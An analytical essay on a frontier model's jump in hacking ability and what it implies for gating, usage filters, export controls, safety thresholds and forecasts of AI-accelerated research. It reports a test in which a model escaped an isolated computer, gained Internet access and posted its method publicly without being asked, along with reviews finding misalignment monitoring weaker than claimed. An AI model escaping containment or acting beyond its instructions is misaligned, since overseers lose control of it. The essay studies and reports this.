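Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access. But it scored zero on exploit development, while Mythos Preview had produced full exploits for 18 of the same 41 bugs in Lee and Brumley's tests. On tasks this long, we can't tell from a score of zero how far behind Kimi K3 was.

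Open models have been catching up faster on simpler security tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's more recent estimate of four to seven months. A gap of that size would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

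However, AISI warned that its findings do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out too early to test this. Its results neither confirm nor refute Millidge's forecast, which runs until April 2027.

Companies with closed models caught up sooner. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but OpenAI also restricts access to its most permissive security models. Gating keeps the skill from the public only until a capable developer releases it without restrictions.

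A rival can also copy a model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Fable 5's filters send suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor security results. A model trained on Fable 5's answers would presumably pick up many of its general skills but few of the blocked ones. If that explains Kimi K3's results, the gate also slowed the spread of security skills. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had done little security training of its own.

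### If the skill comes with general progress

On the broad reading, a developer should test a model in other dangerous domains before releasing it, because its abilities there have probably risen too. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 gave the company reason to add a second gate, for biology.

In one exercise, six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with a specialist, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

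Six teams is a very small sample, and Mythos 5 had clear weaknesses in open-ended research. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but much less clearly than earlier models had. It therefore filtered most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5. It also added a filter for work on building frontier AI models, out of concern about speeding up competitors with weaker safeguards.

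These results fit the broad reading but don't establish it, because Anthropic may have trained the model on biology too. They show that a gate covering only security would have left out another domain that Anthropic considered dangerous.

General progress also makes it harder to keep a model from gaining a skill by leaving out training for it. Opus 5 became good at finding vulnerabilities, though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model in security. A rule that required filters only for models with deliberate security training would have allowed Opus 5 to be released without filters. Anthropic instead looked at what the model could do and gave it filters similar to Fable 5's.

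Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that people with access to source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the binary. This reasoning is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. The filters also block exploit development, so an attacker who finds a flaw with Opus 5 still has to build the attack without the model's help.

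By September, a model Anthropic sold to the public had overtaken one it reserved for vetted organizations. Opus 5.5 went on sale three weeks after the restricted release of Mythos 5.1. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic. It also scored higher on a protein design test, 82.6 percent to 79.1 percent. The scores don't show whether Anthropic had trained Opus 5.5 in these domains. Either way, reserving one model protects the public only briefly, and the developer has to put filters on each new general model that reaches the same level.

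### If better testing produced the jump

If most of a jump comes from tools and spending, gating the new model achieves little, because attackers could get similar results by giving an older model better tools or more attempts. For Mythos Preview, this is more plausible in vulnerability discovery than in exploit development, since Fort's cheap scanner also found real bugs.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly allow for this. They are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to allow at least some searches for flaws those models could find. But a filter has to allow or block a request before anyone knows what the search will find. The correct decision also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

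### The June export controls

Doubts about the filters can affect access to the whole model. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic says weaker models could already do everything this exposed.

The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

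On 26 June, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that exporting the models no longer required a license. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He said the department could restore the restrictions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter security filter.

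For almost three weeks, a concern about one domain kept customers from using the model in any domain. The government could have restricted only the security work, but it doubted whether the filters were strong enough. Anthropic did not have to suspend Opus 4.8, which has different weights. If a developer keeps a less dangerous model on sale, its customers can use that model while a more dangerous one is suspended.

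In response to the controls, some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request.

### What the filters interrupt

Filters are likely to be more disruptive when a dangerous skill overlaps with ordinary work, as security does with debugging.

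At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The stricter filter added in July flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic expected Opus 5's security filters to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. If Fable 5's rate were 5 percent of sessions, Opus 5's would be about 0.75 percent. The comparison is rough because the 5 percent figure covers filters in every domain and predates the July change.

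An average can also hide serious disruption to a small group. Suppose 4 percent of sessions involve professional security work, and the filters interrupt all of those sessions and no others. The average interruption rate would still be below 5 percent, but security professionals would find the model almost useless for their work. Biologists had a similar problem. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after launch, Fable 5's filters passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. The filters later stopped doing this.

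Some of this disruption appears to have been avoidable. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's filters blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did and caught nearly the same share of harmful requests. Anthropic chose the examples itself, so the results may not hold for attackers who carefully disguise what they want.

How much an interruption hurts users also depends on which model takes over. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to it instead of Opus 4.8, so biologists lost less when a request was blocked. But if dangerous skills rise with general ability, a more capable substitute is also more dangerous. Opus 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, which is a good reason to keep sending blocked security requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic does this by default for requests that Opus 5's filters flag.

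Some safeguards burden even customers who never trigger a filter. In June, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Opus 5 has no such requirement for general users.

### Gating before the cause is known

The main argument for gating under uncertainty is that a developer can loosen restrictions later but can't undo an attack. Suppose gating a model would mean losing 1 unit of useful work, and releasing it without a gate would cause 20 units of harm if attackers could exploit its skills. A gate that prevented all of that harm would be worthwhile if the chance of the harm was above 5 percent. If the gate prevented only half, the chance would have to be above 10 percent. The developer can make this estimate before it knows whether the skill came from security training or general progress.

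The time gained helps only if defenders act on it. By early June, Glasswing's partners had reported over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, where by November Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed. Millidge, who expected others to copy Mythos Preview's skills fairly easily, still called Glasswing "the correct response" because it let defenders start early. The narrow reading therefore makes a head start more urgent, though it also suggests a short one.

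Gating takes tools away from defenders as well as attackers. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, need many of the skills that the filters block. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn of Anthropic acknowledges that the company was deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work. Verification helps defenders who qualify, but a small organization may lack the time to apply or the staff to use the access it gets.

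Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap by giving defenders the same kinds of abilities attackers can obtain. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in this view. The argument is strong once attackers already have the skill, but weaker while only a gated model has it, because an open release would then give it to attackers too. Kimi K3's results suggest that exploit development was still at that stage in July.

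Restricted access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can offer its customers something that a competitor without it cannot. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because its Claude Security product runs on Mythos models. It has tried to spread the benefits more widely, including through $35 million in credits for open-source security. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but security teams still apply to Anthropic under the program it launched in October.

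## What does each reading imply for safety thresholds?

Most capability thresholds cover a single domain, such as biological weapons. After a jump in a model's security capabilities, a developer has to decide whether to reassess the domains where it saw no jump. That decision depends on how much of the jump the developer attributes to general progress.

### Thresholds for separate dangers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against four dangers under version 3.1, which was in force when the model came out.

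| Danger | What would count | Finding for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Hard to be confident, so Anthropic applied strong safeguards anyway |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to expert-backed teams in making weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Not crossed |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Wide use, access to sensitive systems and some ability to act covertly | Applies; risk very low but higher than before |
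| Automated research | Replacing or dramatically speeding up large research teams | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

None of these is a threshold for hacking. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its security skills, but the policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgment, rather than its formal thresholds, for the most important decision about the jump.

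General progress can also trigger a threshold written for one domain. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many existing models already gave "significant help" to weapons teams by making people more productive. It wanted the threshold to mean something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and expected to reword it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research.

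OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research and a model's ability to undermine human control. It runs tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels.

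Under either framework, a large enough jump in cybersecurity capability would lead to stronger safeguards against hacking. It would not lead to stronger safeguards in biology unless the model also did well on biology tests. Treating the domains separately in this way suits the narrow reading. It also works on the broad reading, as long as the developer reruns every test and the tests are still hard enough to detect a change.

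Thresholds can also come too late if they apply only at release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that a separate framework the company wrote for legal compliance has no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both choices as necessary for flexibility.

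### Triggers based on computing power

Laws often start from the size of the training run instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

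These triggers make most sense on the broad reading, because bigger training runs tend to improve many abilities at once. A narrow jump can easily happen without setting them off. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 5 percent more to train it on security exercises. The total of 8.4 × 10²⁵ is still below California's line, no matter how good at hacking the model becomes. The model was already above the EU's line, so the exercises trigger nothing new there, although the developer's existing duty to assess risks should cover the new skill.

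Better tools or more attempts at test time don't add to training compute, so a capability jump due to elicitation would not trigger a compute threshold. Training compute is a convenient way to decide which developers have legal duties, but it can't show when a particular model has become dangerous.

### Models that don't advance the frontier

If a jump in one domain suggests progress elsewhere, a lack of general progress might suggest that no domain has become more dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows this argument, since it requires the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of general capability and so needed no new risk finding.

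The argument works well if models differ little in domain-specific skill. If that skill varies with a standard deviation of 3 months of progress, the illustrative figure used earlier, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 months. A new model 3 months behind an older one in general capability would still be ahead of it in a given dangerous domain 24 percent of the time, and in at least one of four unrelated domains 67 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 month, these figures fall to about 2 and 7 percent.

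The argument could have failed badly with Opus 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic had assessed Opus 5 first, Mythos 5 would not have seemed to advance the frontier, because it scored slightly lower on the AECI. Yet Mythos 5 was much better at developing exploits, and a developer that skipped the security tests because the general scores were similar would have missed the difference. The public ECI would not have helped, since it includes almost no security benchmarks.

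Even a model that is weaker in every domain can create a new risk if more people can use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview left out risks from outside use because so few outsiders had access, so its finding doesn't automatically apply to a weaker model sold to the public. In its August report, Anthropic does consider outside use, and judges catastrophic harm from it unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

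A safer version of the argument compares models one risk at a time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, takes roughly this approach. A developer who wants to treat a new model as similarly safe to an earlier one for a particular risk has to compare their scores on benchmarks for that risk. Opus 4.8 would have passed such a comparison with Mythos Preview in exploit development, because it produced full Firefox exploits far less often. This comparison is much better evidence than a general score, though it covers only one risk.

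### Could Mythos Preview automate AI research?

Anthropic found it hardest to rule out the danger of automated AI research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI in a feedback loop. Under version 3.1 of its policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could either substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up progress, for instance by compressing two years of progress into one. The acceleration must be caused by AI, so doubling Anthropic's pace by hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

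Anthropic's suite of automated research tasks was too easy to rule this out. Mythos Preview reached the level Anthropic equates with eight hours of skilled human work on every task for which Anthropic reported that comparison, and the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that have one. But passing these tasks doesn't show that a model can run a research program.

Anthropic then asked 18 staff members about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it. Staff reported that it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities and checking its own work. Anthropic suspected that these five would become less optimistic if someone discussed the question with them, as had happened with the previous model,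 but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

The main reason for the decision was that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The officer based this judgment on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic gave examples of the model's failures. In one session, the model wrote a long technical tutorial in which the user kept finding errors, even after twice asking it to check the facts. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory answers about how Anthropic's own software interface worked. The user eventually suggested a single test request, which showed that the second answer was wrong.

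These are real weaknesses, but we can't tell from a handful of failures how often the model succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for its judgment was hard to explain to outsiders. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on such opaque judgment, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify.

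### From productivity to progress

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with using no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. For example, answers of 2x and 8x have a geometric mean of 4x.

A fourfold increase in productivity doesn't produce a fourfold increase in progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, and extra research effort tends to bring diminishing returns. Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup was less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

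A simple formula shows what this implies. Suppose

speedup = (productivity gain)^*ε*

where *ε*, the elasticity, measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the pace, then 40^*ε* = 2 and *ε* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would therefore speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, well short of the threshold. But if *ε* were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would exactly double the pace. The conclusion depends at least as much on the elasticity, which Anthropic doesn't report, as on the survey.

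The survey could easily be wrong, because people find it hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI and may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If the true gain were only twofold, the speedup would fall to about 1.14 with an elasticity of 0.19. These errors could make the model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Why Anthropic didn't attribute the faster trend to AI

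Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising faster in the period before Mythos Preview, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave four reasons for rejecting this explanation, including the limited effect of productivity on progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had given them little help. If this is correct, it explains the past rise well. But the public can't check it because Anthropic kept the details secret for competitive reasons, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

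Anthropic also pointed out that the rise happened before Mythos Preview could contribute much to research. Any help from AI would have come from earlier models, so the trend can't show what Mythos Preview will do. That is a good reason not to count the rise against the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. The timing is also a problem for the threshold, which Anthropic wants to trigger early in a feedback loop, because a trend in finished models will show a research assistant's effects only after the assistant has been helping for some time.

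The last reason was that when Anthropic investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had followed up only on positive claims. A model could also speed up research through thousands of small contributions that nobody would report as a breakthrough.

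### Acceleration through narrow skills

A model might speed up AI research without being able to replace most researchers if it were extremely good at a few important tasks. Anthropic considered this possible but unlikely by default. It argued that because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models, dramatically accelerating progress would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialized ones in core areas of AI research. It expected staff to readily notice such specialized abilities.

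There is a good mathematical reason to take Anthropic's view seriously. If a model makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

A model that speeds up 30 percent of the work by a factor of 100 speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.4. To double the pace, it must speed up at least half of the work, even if it finishes that part instantly.

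However, the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments became much easier to code and run, researchers might try many more ideas instead of planning carefully. A narrow skill could also ease the shortage of computing power. A model that rewrote training programs to run twice as fast would, in effect, double the chips available for every experiment without replacing any researchers.

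The jump in exploit development is another reason to be cautious about relying on staff to notice. It shows that a model can pull far ahead in one skill, and that saturated tests can hide this from outside observers for weeks. AI research also has many tasks that can be checked automatically, such as making a program run faster, so developers could train for them just as they could for security. However, Anthropic's staff work with the model every day, so they have a much better chance of spotting an extreme skill than outsiders had.

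### What METR concluded

METR had already criticized the reasoning behind Anthropic's previous finding on AI research, which covered Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

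METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if the original report had been the only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that none of this applies to Mythos Preview. The objections to the survey do seem relevant to the later decision, which also relied on a small survey, but by then Anthropic had explicitly considered acceleration through narrow skills.

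METR's tests of the next model, Mythos 5, did not establish an upper limit on its capabilities, so METR could not use them to rule anything out. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR judged the improvement roughly on trend. It thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

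In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, the claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

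The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This makes the criticism more credible than one might expect given Anthropic's veto power.

If a model is considered safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, a jump in one domain can undermine that conclusion. Security is an especially important domain because, as Anthropic pointed out, Mythos Preview's skill at software and security made it better at working around restrictions. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher running the test. The model succeeded by gaining broad Internet access, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

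For a model to cause harm in this way, it has to attempt something harmful and succeed. If a new model attempts harm half as often as the old one but succeeds 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the risk triples even though the model is better behaved. Anthropic similarly described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model yet and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

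METR examined AI research again in November, with much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is meant to trigger before the danger is serious, so a developer that waits for high risk before admitting that a model has crossed it loses the warning.

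The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Under the April wording, this finding alone would not have crossed the threshold, because the company would still have had to work out how much of the speedup AI had caused. Outsiders can't easily work this out. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

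In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought full automation of AI research was still unlikely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Strong results on verifiable tasks could mean that a model is improving at research in general, or mainly at the parts that developers can check automatically.

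### Three rules for responding to a jump

A developer could strengthen safeguards only in the domain where capability jumped. It could instead retest every dangerous domain and strengthen safeguards where the results warrant it, or strengthen safeguards everywhere without waiting for tests.

An example with made-up numbers shows the losses each rule might cause. There are four dangerous domains, and capability has jumped in one of them, security. Safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit of work in each domain, and leaving a newly dangerous skill unprotected causes a loss of 20 units. Testing causes a loss of 0.2 units for each of the other three domains. The tests miss one dangerous skill in five and raise a false alarm for one safe domain in ten.

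If the narrow reading is true, none of the other three domains has become dangerous. If the broad reading is true, each has a one in four chance of having become dangerous, because a general gain doesn't necessarily make a model cross every threshold.

| Rule | Narrow reading true | Broad reading true |
|---|---|---|
| Act only in the domain that jumped | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Retest all dangerous domains | 1.9 | 5.4 |
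| Raise safeguards everywhere | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Acting only on security is the best rule if the narrow reading is true, but a very bad one if the broad reading is true. With these numbers, retesting is best when the broad reading has between about an 8 and 60 percent chance of being true. Below that range, it is best to act only on security, and above it, to raise safeguards everywhere. A developer that doesn't know why a model's security capability jumped would therefore usually do best to retest.

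This result depends heavily on how good the tests are. If they missed half of the dangerous skills instead of one in five, the range in which retesting is best would shrink to about 13 to 27 percent. Saturated tests can have much the same effect, since rerunning them costs money and provides little protection.

In biology tests, Mythos Preview improved at combining published knowledge and, moderately, at designing RNA sequences, but it did worse than Opus 4.6 at evading the checks that companies use to screen orders for dangerous genetic material. In a planning exercise, no participant who used the model produced a catastrophic scenario without critical flaws. Without these tests, a developer might have overestimated the change by assuming that the model's biology skills had risen as much as its security skills, or missed real gains by assuming they hadn't changed.

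Raising safeguards in every domain means the developer doesn't have to decide quickly which reading is right, but it only helps if the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers. Broad restrictions also interrupt harmless work in every domain, which gives the developer a strong commercial reason to loosen them.

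A developer can combine the last two rules by restricting every dangerous domain while it tests, then loosening the restrictions where the results are reassuring. If testing takes a few weeks, the extra restrictions are a small burden compared with a year of unnecessary filters. Mythos Preview's limited release had much the same effect, because its terms allowed partners to use the model only for security work. The approach depends on tests that can detect a dangerous model, so it is weakest in AI research, where Anthropic had to fall back on staff judgment.

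If the jump came from better testing, the developer should also retest its older models. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context in its research tests when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores didn't change its earlier conclusions. If retesting had shown that an older model was over a threshold, the danger would have existed since that model's release, and restricting only the new model would not have removed it.

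## What does each reading imply for forecasts?

On the broad reading, a jump in one domain may mean that AI in general is ahead of schedule, so a forecaster should expect other developments sooner too. On the narrow reading, the forecaster should change only the dates for that domain, and on the measurement reading, almost no dates at all. Even a forecaster who is sure that a gain was general has to work out whether it will last and whether further gains will follow at the same rate.

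### Outlier, level shift or faster pace

If the jump is an outlier, later models fall back to the old trend. If it is a level shift, they keep their lead over that trend but improve at the old pace. If it is a sign of a faster pace, the lead keeps growing.

Suppose the best models have been gaining 12 points a year on some index, and a new model scores 6 points above the trend. Three patterns would look the same on the day of release. The model may be an outlier, it may be the first at a higher level, or the developer may have doubled its pace six months earlier and released nothing until now, gaining 12 points in that time instead of 6.

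| Pattern | Lead over old trend at release | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Wait for an ability that the old trend put two years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 months |
| Level shift | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 months |
| Doubled pace | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 9 months |

Measurement error makes the patterns harder to tell apart. Anthropic's 95 percent intervals for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on the AECI extend at least 4 points either way, so the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about 6 points. In the example, a level shift and a doubled pace differ by 6 points only after six months. With more models and benchmarks, forecasters could tell them apart sooner. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But they simulated a single clean break in the trend, and noted that a real acceleration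 might be more gradual.

Targeted training would tend to produce a level shift in its own domain if the developer kept using it, but would barely affect a general index. If the developer left it out of later models, the jump would look like an outlier. A larger model would raise the general level once. The lead would last if its successors were just as large, but the pace of improvement would increase only if the developer kept scaling faster than before.

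AI-assisted research is the most natural explanation for a lasting speedup, because better models would help build the next ones. Its effects should appear gradually and after a delay, since a new model takes months to train. Better tools or bigger test budgets would raise scores only once.

### Eight months of progress in two

In spring 2026, one forecaster interpreted Mythos Preview as over eight months of progress in two. The figure came from the highest of Anthropic's slope ratios for its AECI scores, about 4.3. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equals 8.6 months at the old pace.

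The forecaster noticed the scores didn't quite support this. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 was at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which implies about seven months of progress if Opus 4.6 was on the trend line. The gain was large by any of these calculations, but the highest figure depends on a slope between just two models.

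The forecaster then converted the gain into task length, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This length had been doubling about every three months. At 4.3 times that pace, it would double every 0.7 months, or almost three times between the two launches, rising from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to about 87. Seven months of progress would instead give about 62 hours.

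If task length then doubled every month for seven months, it would reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The forecaster didn't think this was likely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, perhaps because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. The forecaster still gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028.

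### What the next models scored

The first evidence seemed to support the outlier view. Opus 4.7, launched nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old AECI trend, within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier either. But both belonged to Anthropic's cheaper Opus line, so their scores couldn't show whether the next Mythos model would keep the lead.

The table compares later scores with those predicted under each pattern. The predictions start from scores of about 152 for Opus 4.6 and 159 for Mythos Preview, read off the chart in Opus 4.7's system card. They assume gains of 13.6 points a year (the old pace), 29 points a year, or 67 points a year (the pace implied by Anthropic's highest ratio).

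| Model | Back on old trend | Level shift | 29 points a year | 67 points a year | Actual score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 157 | 161 | 164 | 171 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Opus 5, July | 158 | 163 | 168 | 179 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) |

The fastest pace clearly didn't continue. A level shift fits both models best, though the intervals are wide. Anthropic refits the index as it adds data, which can move older scores by a point or two, so small differences from these predictions mean little.

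Mythos 5 was about 5 points above the line through the Claude models that preceded Mythos Preview, but right on a line that starts at Mythos Preview and rises at the old pace, so whether it was above trend depends on the line used. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models describes Mythos 5.1 as on trend, but that trend is the one for the Mythos era, which already includes the jump.

### Signs of a faster pace

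By November, there was better evidence that the pace had increased too. METR had spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

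If the pace did increase in October 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview came out, the extra 14 points a year would have added about 7 points by its release. That could account for the model's entire 5.8-point general lead over the old trend. But Opus 4.7 should then have been about 7 points ahead as well, and it was only 1 point ahead, so something else, such as a difference in size, must have separated the two models.

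A combination of the two patterns fits better. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the scores well. Scores for the Opus models alone had recently risen by about 35 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic was training them on output from Mythos models. If so, that pace would be temporary, since the smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones forever. dprkay also warned that the error bars were big enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

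Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos and no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they depend on Anthropic's data and METR's reading of it.

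The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and that the speedup was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gave for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

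### Was AI doing the research?

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not simply started growing faster. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking how METR weighed the alternatives.

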